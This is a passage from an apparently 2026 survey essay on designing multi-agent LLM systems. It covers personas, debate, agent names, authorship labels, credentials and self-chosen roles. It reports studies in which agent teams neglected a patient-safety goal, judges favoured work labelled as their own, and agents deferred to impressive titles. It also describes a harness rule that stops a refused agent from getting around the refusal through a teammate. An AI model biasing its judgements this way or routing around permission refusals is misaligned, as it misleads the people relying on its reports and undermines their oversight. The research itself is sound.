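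The two engineer personas mainly changed the length of the output. With Ron's biography, Opus wrote 30% less and GPT-5.5 wrote 25% less, though the biography mentions that Ron's code tends to be short. Neither persona improved correctness, but the tasks were too easy to show much improvement.

Kassis also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash as an agent with tools on 60 bioinformatics problems, running each three times with the plain prompt and three times with the full bioinformatician profile. It solved 56.7% with the plain prompt and 46.7% with the profile. The profile hurt mostly by using up tokens. Each run was limited to 600,000 tokens, counting everything the model read on every turn, and a profile of typical length uses about 240,000 of them over 50 turns. Of the 180 runs with each prompt, 88 hit the token or time limit with the profile and 61 with the plain prompt. In the first round, runs that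 finished were right about 88% of the time with either prompt. Anthropic's reviewer prompt is too short to use up the token limit this way.

### What reconciles the results

Differences in the task and the measure explain much of the disagreement. In Hu and colleagues' tests, personas lowered accuracy on questions that depend on remembered facts but raised ratings where format and tone count. Code review depends on both recall and presentation, because the model has to recognise a bug and then report it usefully. A team that judges reviews by how professional they sound may therefore prefer a persona that doesn't help the model find more bugs.

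Prompt length has a less consistent effect. In Hu and colleagues' tests, longer personas reduced MMLU performance more than shorter ones did, but also improved safety more. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, adding thousands of words to the opening sentence lowered accuracy by only about half a point, but raised the price of an answer to between 2.2 and 4.5 times that of the plain prompt.

The effect of a persona depends heavily on the model. Hu and colleagues found that personas reduced accuracy more, and improved safety more, in models with more training in following system prompts. The two reasoning models they tested improved at reasoning, coding and STEM with any persona, even one that didn't match the subject, so the gain may have come from the extra text rather than the expertise. Some products already adjust the persona to the model. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the coding agent OpenCode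 tells Claude models that they are "the best coding agent on the planet", while its default prompt describes a command-line tool that helps with software.

The baseline prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", also assigns a persona, so Kassis compared a scientist with an assistant, not with a model that had no persona.

None of these studies measured how many bugs a tool-using code reviewer finds when the opening role sentence is removed from its prompt. Judging by the results for recent models, removing it would probably change the tone and length of the reviews more than the number of bugs found. Using an unsuitable persona is riskier than leaving the persona out.

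### Teams with different personas

Personas that don't improve a single agent might still help a team if they make its agents think differently. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, copies of one model shared most of their errors, so voting among them helped little. Giving the copies different personas would help such a vote if it made their errors less alike without making each copy much worse.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested this on 23 small open-weight models. Three copies of a model answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds, then settled the answer by majority vote. Some teams had no personas. Others had three, chosen from a list of 50 to be as different from each other as possible; one on the list was a Zen master who speaks in koans. To separate the effect of debate from that of extra attempts, the researchers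 also took a majority vote of nine independent answers from the same model.

They measured how different the personas were with the determinant of a table of similarities between them. For two personas with similarity s, this is

D = 1 − s²

so D is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. The next table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | One answer | Debate | Debate with personas | Vote of nine |
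| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 75.2 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 | 80.6 |

The personas lowered the accuracy of debate on every benchmark, and the vote of nine matched or beat debate without personas. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, because the agents had to reread each other's answers.

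Ferreira and colleagues then varied how different the personas were. Teams with three nearly identical personas did worst, scoring between 4.2 and 7.3 points lower than teams without personas on the last three benchmarks. More varied teams lost less, so the harm came from having personas rather than from their variety. More varied personas also didn't increase first-round disagreement between the agents, which voting depends on.

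These personas were deliberately odd and unrelated to the questions. A team of security, performance and test reviewers would be a fairer case, but its members would also have different checklists, which could produce the variety without any personas. The loss was smaller for more capable models. With the largest, Llama-4-Scout, the team with varied personas beat the vote of nine on MMLU, 87% to 83%, but this was a single model on 100 questions.

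Using different models is more promising than using different personas, though the models' strength matters more than their variety. Ferreira and colleagues built 80 teams of three different models, and teams of strong models scored 93.7% while teams of weak ones scored 75.6%. As with copies of one model, debate added nothing, averaging 88.4% against 89.4% for a vote among the same models. Votes among several weak or middling models sometimes beat the best member by more than ten points. *EAPO* (2025) likewise finds that help from other models is most useful when the main model is small, and that weaker helpers can hurt a strong main model.

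Xiang and colleagues found the same in code review. The pass rate rose from 71.6% to 89.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, but fell from 91.4% to 82.8% when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's with the same reviewer prompt. The best combination scored slightly below Claude working alone and cost nearly twice as much.

Debate seems to do little because the agents have nothing new to tell each other. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents switched their answer in only 4.1 to 5.2% of turns, even when told to disagree and when running on different models. The paper recommends giving agents different information, environments or tools instead, which a subagent can have but a persona can't supply. It leaves testing that recommendation to future work.

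Personas help more with open-ended questions, when the aim is a range of opinions. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, asked seven models 100 such questions, had each model answer as 20 different people, and measured how much the opinions differed. On most models, one sentence naming an occupation, such as elementary school teacher, produced most of the increase in variety. Adding age, race and other details sometimes reduced it. A higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, had almost no effect, and the same was true of an instruction to consider diverse perspectives.

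Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Chameleon's Limit* that when eight models answered under detailed human profiles, their answers fell into clusters, while human answers spread out more evenly. Adding more profiles didn't solve this. Twenty personas may therefore amount to only a few distinct points of view. They are still useful for listing possible objections to a design, but not for estimating how many people would raise each one.

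Personas may also help agents divide up a task. In the group experiments in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), the choice of personas made no clear difference. The paper suggests that simply having a persona gave each agent a way to set itself apart from the others. If so, a plain label might work just as well.

### Several personas in one context

A single prompt can also assign the model several roles. For example, the model could discuss the login page as a security expert, a performance expert and a tester, and then give a joint verdict. This costs less than running three subagents, because the model reads the code only once. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which one model plays a set of personas that depends on the task.

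However, the second expert's answer then follows the first expert's in the same text. If the answers are a₁ and a₂ and the role prompts r₁ and r₂, two separate contexts give

P(a₁, a₂) = P(a₁ | r₁) × P(a₂ | r₂)

while one context gives

P(a₁, a₂) = P(a₁ | r₁, r₂) × P(a₂ | r₁, r₂, a₁)

If the security expert wrongly approves the password check, the tester, working in the same context, starts from that approval. The tester may also build on a good observation, so sharing a context isn't always worse than using separate ones. But agreement among three personas in one context is even weaker evidence than agreement among three subagents on the same model.

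None of these studies compares the same personas in one context and in several. The closest evidence is from experiments by Li and by Xu and colleagues, where one conversation mostly performed about as well as several agents on short tasks. But those experiments combined working instructions, not just personas.

Reviews have a more specific reason to use a separate context, which is that Khullar and colleagues found that models gave generous ratings to code in their own earlier turns. If the writer becomes a "strict reviewer" in the same conversation, the code is still in one of its own earlier turns. Using several personas in one context is therefore an easy way to collect different concerns about a change, but a poor way to check whether the change is correct.

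## Why agents are given names

The name `code-reviewer` is mainly for the harness, the main agent, other agents and people. It is easy to confuse with the reviewer's persona because both describe a job, but only the persona is part of the system prompt. Anthropic's list of what a fresh subagent receives at the start doesn't include the subagent's name, so the reviewer may finish its work without ever seeing it.

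### A key for the harness

A Claude Code subagent definition requires only two settings, a name and a description. Anthropic writes that "identity comes only from the name" setting, so the file can have any filename and can move between subfolders of the project's agent folder without effect. When the main agent requests a `code-reviewer`, the harness looks up the definition with that name. The name also determines the folder where the reviewer keeps its notes. The rule `Agent(code-reviewer)` in the user's settings stops the main agent from starting the reviewer. A hook can use the name to run a script only when that type of subagent starts or stops.

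If an organisation, a project and a user each define a `code-reviewer`, Claude Code uses the organisation's definition. The project's takes precedence over the user's. But if two files in the same project folder declare the same name, Claude Code loads only one of them, depending on the order in which the file system lists them. Someone who copies the reviewer's file, changes the checklist and forgets to change the name could therefore get either checklist. Users can also reuse a name on purpose, for example to make searches cheaper by replacing the built-in `Explore` subagent with one that runs on Haiku.

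An agent's name doesn't guarantee that its configuration is unchanged. Claude Code picks up an edited definition within seconds, so the next `code-reviewer` may have a different prompt, tools and model from the last one, but the same name and notes.

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a slower version of this problem. SemaClaw is an open-source framework for personal agents that keep their identity for months. Each agent has a folder with its memory, logs and a persona file, which both the user and the agent can edit. If a reviewer's persona file gradually turns into that of a general assistant, the agent is still listed as "code-reviewer", and the main agent may keep sending it code to review. Zhu and colleagues write that they have no way to detect this drift.

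### Choosing whom to delegate to

When SemaClaw delegates a subtask, the main agent's model decides which agent suits it and writes that agent's name. An ordinary program then looks for a registered agent whose name or folder label matches exactly, ignoring capitalization. The program doesn't check whether the model chose well.

When delegating, Claude Code's main agent relies largely on a subagent's description, which can include things that don't fit in a name. The description of the code reviewer in Anthropic's 2025 example ends with "Use immediately after writing or modifying code", so it specifies when to delegate as well as to whom. It begins with the word "Expert", which might make the main agent delegate more often but can't improve the review, because the description isn't part of the reviewer's system prompt.

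Anthropic advises making each description specific enough to single out one subagent. This fits Li's finding that models choose less accurately between skills with similar descriptions. Claude Code has a command for testing plugins, which are installable packages of extensions that can include subagents. The command runs realistic prompts with and without the plugin and scores how reliably the main agent delegates to the plugin's subagents.

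### An address for messages

A type name like `code-reviewer` isn't enough to address a message, because several reviewers may be running from the same definition. The main agent can therefore name an individual subagent when starting it, and use that name to send it messages later.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which a lead starts several "teammates" that can message each other directly. The lead names each teammate, and the harness gives each one a mailbox file with its name. Users can also choose the names, so they know what to type later.

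When this feature is on, a subagent that the main agent names in an interactive session usually starts as a teammate instead. It can then take tasks from a shared list, and it stays available after finishing its first one. It works in the main directory even if its definition specifies a separate worktree, unless the main agent asks for isolation in the request itself. The harness makes these changes in response to the name, so the model doesn't have to read it.

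A name can also pass from one agent to another. Suppose the main agent starts a reviewer named `auth-review` and, while it is still working, starts another under the same name. A follow-up question about a file that only the first reviewer has read would now reach the wrong agent. To prevent this, Anthropic's harness tracks which agent each name has reached. Because `auth-review` now belongs to the second reviewer, the harness blocks the message and reports to the main agent which agent has the name. The main agent can then address the first reviewer by its agent ID, which the harness assigned when that reviewer started.

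IDs also last longer than names. If Claude Code has summarised the older part of a long conversation and the user then restarts the program, names from before the summary no longer work, but IDs do.

Separate sessions can also have duplicate names, as Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* explains. If a user gives a session a name that another live session on the machine already has, Claude Code changes the new name to a variant. Sessions can still end up sharing a name, for example when one runs an older version of the program. The main agent's list then shows a short identifier next to each session, and the main agent uses that identifier in the address.

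### What a random identifier could do

Suppose we replaced `code-reviewer` with `a7f3` everywhere and left the description alone.

| What the name is for | Would `a7f3` work? |
| :- | :- |
| Finding the definition and the notes | Yes, if it stays the same from one run to the next |
| Matching permission rules and hooks | Yes, but a person reading the rule couldn't tell what it blocks |
| Helping the main agent delegate | Probably, if the description is good |
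| Addressing a message | Yes, and more reliably, because nothing else has the same identifier |
| Letting people choose an agent and follow its work | Not without a list of what each identifier means |

The third answer is a guess based on how delegation works, and it depends on the harness. SemaClaw's main agent gets a list with each agent's name, folder and message channel. It may also have some information about their personas, but a random name would hinder delegation more there than in a harness that describes its agents more fully.

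Meaningful agent names are most useful to people. Claude Code shows a delegation as a line such as `code-improver(Suggest code improvements)`, and a user with five subagents running can quickly see which one needs permission to run a command.

### Rosters

Names matter more when several people share the same agents. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes how the company's staff work with agents in the chat program Slack. One agent on a project might be responsible for data analysis, another might enforce the design standard and a third might combine research findings. One engineering team began writing rosters that listed the role of each person and agent. When the project became more complex, the team added a release manager agent to handle new software releases.

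Anthropic's two main reasons for naming agents are that specific roles make it easy to see who is responsible for a task, and that people can keep track of the team as the number of agents grows. Without clear roles, people end up running private agents that duplicate each other's work. For example, several people might each have an agent calculate the same metrics, when one shared agent could do it once and show everyone the same numbers.

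This is a company's report of its own practice, in a post that also promotes its product for Slack. The post doesn't compare teams that kept a roster with teams that didn't. The advice is plausible, but part of the benefit may come from deciding who does what, which a team must do before writing a roster.

"Responsible" also means less for an agent than for an employee. If a release goes wrong, the team can use the release manager's entry to find which agent's instructions and logs to check. According to Anthropic, people still set the goals and review the output.

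### One safety lead among eight coders

There is experimental evidence that assigning a responsibility to one agent changes what a team does. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks with a safety goal and a business goal that could not both be met, so each agent or team had to choose a trade-off.

In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, so even a perfect program would cost

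(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The standard team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the program into eight modules and gave one to each coder, and the coders couldn't message each other. Each combination of model and setup had about 30 runs. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

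Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, an effect psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. A coder responsible for one module may never run the whole program, and one who notices missed sepsis cases may treat them as another coder's problem. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They calculated how much better each setup did than the standard team, and how much of that gain remained after accounting for these three behaviours.

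| Setup | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Gain left after accounting for the three behaviours |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. On average, this closed the gap, and about three quarters of the gain was associated with more testing, noticing and fixing. The safety document, in which the manager wrote the safety requirements before dividing up the work, hardly affected those behaviours. Srinivasan and colleagues think it made the coders more cautious within their own modules. The gain from the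 group chat wasn't statistically significant.

The experiment didn't test the title "safety lead" on its own, because the lead also received a task and the authority to carry it out. In another setup, every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and had instructions to fix any safety problem, whichever module it came from. Each coder had much the same power as the lead, since all of them already had tools for editing the shared files, yet this setup didn't reliably close the gap. The benefit seems to come from giving the job to one agent, so a coder labelled `a7f3` with the same assignment might have done just as well.

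The safety lead's effect was uneven with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1, and only the combination of lead and document worked reliably across models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. The gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other models. The lead alone helped inconsistently, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of teams running on Opus 4.1 above the single agent's.

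Another weakness is that the model that analysed the transcripts for the three behaviours knew how each program had scored. This could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. All the agents were Claude models. Because a safer program also costs more, a hospital would count the change as an improvement only if it agreed with the single agent's trade-off.

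For the login page, the result suggests making one reviewer responsible for security across all the files, rather than reminding every reviewer to consider it.

### When a model can see who wrote something

A name or label that reaches another model can change how that model judges the work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, measured this with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model repeatedly picked 20 story elements from a list of 200. The models then rated these selections on a seven-point scale. The selections contained no new text, so a judge couldn't recognise its own style.

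The researchers paired one of a judge model's own selections with one of another model's that the judge had rated about equally without labels. They showed the judge each selection twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Selections scored 0.43 points higher under the first label, regardless of who had made them. Six of the ten models both raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

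Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling a model it had written a piece of code made little difference to its rating. This may be because code either works or doesn't, while the quality of story elements is a matter of taste. Chae and colleagues leave open whether their effect extends to tasks with right answers. In a second test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered feasibility scores, so the bias doesn't always favour the model's own work.

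In debates, models more often err the other way and defer to their peers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had five copies of a model answer questions, with each copy seeing its own previous answer and one peer's. They looked at cases where the two answers differed. In their model of the debate, an agent starts with some belief in each answer, a(own) and a(peer), and adds a weight for seeing each one, w(own) and w(peer). With T as the total of all beliefs and weights,

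P(switch to peer's answer) − P(keep own answer) = [a(peer) − a(own) + w(peer) − w(own)] / T

Suppose the only two possible answers are the agent's own and its peer's, and each starts with a belief of 3. If both get a weight of 1, the agent is equally likely to switch or stay. If the peer's answer gets a weight of 3 because of its label, the agent switches 60% of the time. Since all the agents are copies, differences in belief should cancel out over many questions, and any remaining difference suggests that the labels have an effect.

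The largest effect was on medical questions with Qwen2.5-32B, an older open-weight model. When the prompt marked which answer was whose, agents switched to the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept their own 19% of the time. Without the labels, they switched 51% of the time and kept their own 49% of the time. They also gave up a correct answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often without the labels, but corrected a wrong answer only 15% less often. Across five models and four benchmarks, the labels pushed agents towards their peers' answers in 18 of 20 cases. Removing the labels didn't always restore balance, and Llama-8B went from favouring its peer's medical answers to favouring its own.

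An agent's title can have a similar effect. *Belief in Authority* (2026) tested agents with different roles in ChatEval, a system in which agents discuss how good an answer is. Roles that suggest expertise or personal standing had more influence than roles that only carry formal power, even when the researchers controlled what the agents said. The agents with authority mostly kept their positions while the others gave way, rather than persuading them. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) recommends giving an agent more weight only if it has a record of being right, not because it is labelled "expert" or "team lead". It also found that peers who agree on a wrong answer are more effective at misleading a model than peers who agree on the right answer are at correcting it.

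If one of three reports comes from a subagent named `senior-security-expert`, the name may lead the main agent to give that report more weight than its evidence deserves. A plain name such as `security-review` identifies what the report covers without implying that it is right.

### Labels that divide a group

Labels can also affect how agents work together. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma et al., 2026) tested groups of 9 to 25 agents in two games. In one, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes, and in the other they had to vote members out until only a few were left. Each agent could message two others per round. The agents ran on small open-weight models from three to five families, such as Gemma and Qwen.

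The agents had no reason to favour their own model family, because all the agents won or lost together. But when labels showed each agent's family, they split into groups along those lines. On a scale where 0 means the groups were unrelated to the labels and 1 means they matched perfectly, the split was 0.24 to 0.76 with true labels and 0.02 to 0.08 with none. When the labels were shuffled, so that a Qwen model might be labelled Gemma, the groups followed the false labels, and the split was still 0.18 to 0.69. The agents also split when the labels were colours instead of family names.

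The split made the games harder to win. On average, groups with labels needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

These games may exaggerate the problem. They have no best leader, so a visible label is one of the few things agents can use to choose a candidate. A code review gives them more information. But Del Giudice and colleagues also found the split on a benchmark of difficult science questions.

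The experiment isn't evidence against giving agents individual names. Only the group label changed between conditions. Agents could tell each other apart in all of them, since they had to vote for one another and choose whom to message. The researchers recommend showing agents what their peers can do, but not which company's model those peers run on. The main agent or harness can keep that information for assigning work and tracing errors.

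An agent needs some information about who sent a message. When one Claude Code session messages another, the harness labels the message as coming from another session and not from the user. Without that label, the receiving agent might mistake another agent's suggestion for an instruction from the user.

### Human names and characters

Some designers give agents human-like identities as well as job titles. SemaClaw's persona file starts with the agent's name and is meant to keep its character stable between sessions. Zhu and colleagues prefer lasting agents to ones created for a single task because a reviewer that has handled dozens of reviews can draw on its memory of them. This is a reason for a stable identity, but not necessarily a human one, since the memory would be just as useful in a folder named `code-reviewer` as in one named Maya.

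A human name can be easier to remember, but it doesn't tell a new colleague what the agent does. It may also make copies of one model look more independent than they are. "Maya and Ron both approved the change" sounds like two opinions, even if both reviewers run on the same model and would miss the same bug. A name that appears only in the interface can't affect the model's work, but one that comes with a biography in the prompt can, as the librarian persona did.

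Anthropic has come to describe subagents in less personal terms. It called them both "AI personalities" and "AI assistants" in its 2025 documentation, but kept only "assistants" in the 2026 version.

People react to labels about who made something. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 AI models judged how well passages captured a literary style. Both groups favoured passages labelled as human work. The labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. The bias remained with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and with a label crediting the AI's passage to "an award-winning AI".

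This makes it plausible that a human-sounding name could raise people's trust in an agent's work, but the study measured taste in writing, and it compared human with AI authorship rather than an AI named Maya with an AI named `code-reviewer`. It would take a separate experiment to test whether a human name leads people to check an agent's code less carefully, or to blame the agent instead of the person who deployed it.

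### Names and accounts

A name is enough to find an agent inside a harness. An outside service, such as a code host or a company database, needs an account credential, such as a password or an access token. If three agents share an account, the service's records can't show which of them deleted a file, even if each agent has a different name. Subagents in OpenAI's Agents API have this problem because they inherit the main agent's credentials.

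Anthropic writes that the agents in its Slack channels have their own credentials. This would let a company limit or cut off the release manager agent's access without affecting anyone else's account. But an agent's access may vary under the same name. In a shared channel, @Claude works with its own credentials, while in a private message it can also reach private information through the user's personal connections. To reconstruct what happened, a company would need to record both the agent's name and the account used for each action.

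Claude Code has a smaller version of this problem. When a subagent writes to another session, the message arrives under the name of the subagent's session. The subagent's name appears only in the text, and a reply goes to the main agent. The harness also blocks a message sent on the same machine if the receiving program isn't the expected one.

An agent's name gives it no authority, even when the name is correct. In Claude Code, neither subagents nor teammates in agent teams can grant permissions, and a teammate that was refused an action can't get around the refusal by asking another teammate to do it. The harness needs these rules because models give extra weight to impressive titles. If `security-lead` tells the release manager that a risky command has been approved, the user still gets the usual permission prompt.

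## Whether role prompts written in advance reduce autonomy

Whoever wrote the role prompt for Anthropic's code reviewer decided, before any user made a request, that the reviewer would start from the recent changes, check eight points and sort its findings by severity. Critics argue that pre-written roles hold capable models back. They prefer run-time roles, which the main agent writes when it delegates, or self-chosen roles, which the working agent picks for itself.

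### Involvement during the work

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever made the request, and can be another agent. The paper names its five levels of autonomy after the user's role in the work.

| Level | The user is | What the user does |
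| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | an operator | plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | a collaborator | shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| 3 | a consultant | gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | an approver | steps in only for blockers and risky actions |
| 5 | an observer | can watch, or switch the agent off |

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a later scheme for rating the risks of companies' own agents, adopted these levels. In these levels the "consultant" is the user, but in an older scale that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also covers, it is the AI.

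Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. A strong model has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every step, while a weak one can run alone on a simple job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it works in the background all day without supervision.

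On this scale, the code reviewer is at about level 4. The main agent normally does nothing between sending the delegation message and reading the report, and the programmer only approves certain tool requests. The role prompt's instruction to begin at once supports this independence. Deleting the checklist wouldn't change the reviewer's level, because the scale measures how often a user gets involved during the work, and a role prompt settles matters before the work starts. We therefore also need to ask who makes which choices.

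### Five choices

| Choice | Pre-written role | Run-time role | Self-chosen role |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The goal | the main agent, within the role's scope | the main agent | whoever sets the team's task |
| The role | a person | the main agent | the working agent |
| The method | a person sets the outline | the main agent sets the outline | the working agent |
| Whether to take part | the main agent | the main agent | the working agent, if the system allows it |
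| When to stop or ask | the working agent, within the harness's limits | the same | the same |

When the main agent writes a subagent's role at run time, the system as a whole no longer depends on its human designer to foresee the subtask. The subagent itself gains much less autonomy, because it is still assigned its role. The main agent may even give it less discretion than a person would have.

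One of AOrchestra's tasks was to count how many of twelve zodiac figures in a museum exhibition have a visible hand. The main agent's first delegation prescribed five steps and suggested catalogue numbers for the figures, but those numbers belonged to unrelated drawings. The system took ten attempts and spent $3.06 to reach the right answer, 11. A general role prompt for museum research, written in advance, couldn't have contained that mistake because its author wouldn't have known about the exhibition.

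The last row depends more on the harness and the instructions than on who wrote the role. Claude Code removes the tool for asking the user questions from every subagent, but any role prompt can include an instruction to report back when the task is unclear. A prompt can discourage an action but can't prevent it, so the hard limits come from the tool list and permissions.

### Agents that pick their own roles

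*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) makes the strongest published claim for self-chosen roles. It describes more than 20,000 runs with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents, and calls pre-assigned roles an "anti-pattern" that imposes human limitations on models. A language model can be an architect in one call and an analyst in the next, without the retraining a person would need to change profession.

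Dochkina compared four protocols for dividing a task. The pilot used eight agents on GPT-4.1-mini and averaged results across the two hardest of four task levels. The main test used 16 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tasks from the second-hardest level, such as planning a company's move to a new security architecture.

| Protocol | Who picks the roles | What an agent sees of the others | Pilot | Main test |
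| :- | :- | :- | -: | -: |
| Coordinator | one agent, for all the others | its own assignment | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | each agent | the finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | each agent | the roles the others intend to take | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | each agent | roles from previous tasks | 0.503 | not reported |

In the Coordinator protocol, the first agent analyses the task and assigns the roles, and the others then work in parallel. In Sequential, the agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads everything the earlier agents produced, then either chooses a role and contributes or decides not to take part. In Broadcast, the agents announce their intended roles in one round and make their final decisions in a second. In Shared, all agents decide at once.

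A judge model, GPT-5.4 in the main test, rated each solution from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and actionability. The score is

Q = (accuracy + completeness + coherence + actionability) / 16

so 0.875 corresponds to 14.0 points out of 16, and 0.767 to 12.3. The advantage also appeared with two open-weight models. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.829 in Sequential and 0.738 under a coordinator, and GLM-5 scored 0.800 and 0.713.

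These differences are clear, but we can't attribute them to role choice, because the protocols also differ in what the agents read. Under the coordinator, no agent sees another's finished work. In Sequential, the last of 16 agents can read up to 15 contributions and fill the gaps. Dochkina doesn't report a test that would separate the two effects, in which a coordinator assigns the roles and the agents then work in turn, reading what came before.

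The other results suggest that reading finished work matters more than choosing roles. Agents also chose their own roles in Broadcast and Shared, and in the pilot both did worse than the coordinator. Dochkina attributes Shared's low score to agents duplicating each other's roles. The paper's explanation for Sequential's success, that finished work is more reliable information than intentions, old records or one agent's plan, doesn't depend on agents choosing their own roles.

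### Free roles against fixed roles

A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the role. Teams of eight agents worked either with fixed roles or "free-form", choosing for themselves.

| Model | Free roles | Fixed roles |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.594 | 0.574 |
| GLM-5 | 0.519 | 0.574 |

When free to organise themselves, Claude scored 0.3 points higher out of 16 and GLM-5 scored 0.9 lower. Dochkina concludes that self-organisation helps only models above a capability threshold, and that reaching it requires judging one's own competence, reasoning in several steps and following instructions precisely. The idea is plausible, but results from two models aren't enough to locate a threshold, and the paper gives no significance test for either difference. Claude's gain is small enough that chance could easily explain it.

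GLM-5 also provides the best evidence about the larger experiment. It did worse in the free-form test when it chose its own roles, but in the larger experiment it scored 12% higher in Sequential than under the coordinator. If choosing its own roles doesn't help GLM-5, something else in Sequential must have produced that gain.

Dochkina also argues for freedom by comparing Claude's score of 0.875 in Sequential with its 0.689 in an earlier experiment with fixed roles. However, the earlier teams were twice as large and worked in a different structure, and DeepSeek scored higher with fixed roles (0.978) than in Sequential (0.829).

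The agents are free not to take part in a task. In Sequential, Claude agents declined to contribute 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8%. In a team of 16, that is one or two agents per task with Claude, and one agent in every eight tasks with GLM-5. An agent that sees the others have finished the job saves tokens by staying out. Dochkina links voluntary abstention to better work, but the evidence is again the averages of two protocols, 0.875 and 0.767, and those protocols differ in other ways too. Dochkina also writes that weaker models abstain too much, which doesn't fit GLM-5's 0.8%.

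### What 5,006 role names show

Teams of eight agents came up with 5,006 different role names across all their tasks. Dochkina takes this as a sign that the agents reinvent their specialisations for each task instead of keeping fixed roles.

The count compares only names, so "API security analyst" and "security reviewer for APIs" would count as two roles even if both agents wrote the same paragraph. Teams of 64 agents produced 5,010 names, only four more than teams of eight, so the total is a poor measure of how finely a team divided its work. We also can't assume that a new name changes what a model does. In Kassis's tests, a model given the profile of an unrelated profession did about as well on science questions as one given the right profile.

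A list of role names isn't enough to show that a team of agents divided its labour usefully, though it may well have. One could check how many different ways of working there were by hiding the names and seeing whether a reader can tell the contributions apart, or by swapping two agents' role names and seeing whether their contributions change.

The scores are also limited because the tasks were synthetic and a model judged the answers. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may give longer answers higher scores, and plans to have human graders check the results. This bias could favour Sequential in particular, because later agents can add to earlier work, and completeness makes up a quarter of the score. Repeating the free-role test on software tasks would be more convincing, because automated tests can check the answers.

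### AOrchestra's case for run-time roles

Ruan and colleagues object that fixed roles leave gaps and require manual work, so AOrchestra's main agent specifies each subagent at run time.

They tested AOrchestra on 165 GAIA questions, 70 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 100 software issues from SWE-bench Verified. The main agent always ran on Gemini-3-Flash, while the subagents' model varied. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt. The competitors are ReAct (a simple loop of reasoning and actions), Mini-SWE (a minimal coding agent) and OpenHands (a general agent platform), all of which worked without AOrchestra's main agent. Claude Code has its own column.

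| Model | Benchmark | AOrchestra | Best of the three | Claude Code |
| :- | :- | -: | :- | -: |
| Gemini-3-Flash | GAIA | 80.0 | 66.1 (OpenHands) | not run |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Terminal-Bench | 52.9 | 34.3 (Mini-SWE) | 32.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | SWE-bench | 82.0 | 64.0 (ReAct) | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GAIA | 67.9 | 63.6 (OpenHands) | not run |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Terminal-Bench | 31.4 | 30.0 (Mini-SWE) | not run |
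| DeepSeek-V3.2 | SWE-bench | 76.0 | 84.0 (Mini-SWE) | not run |
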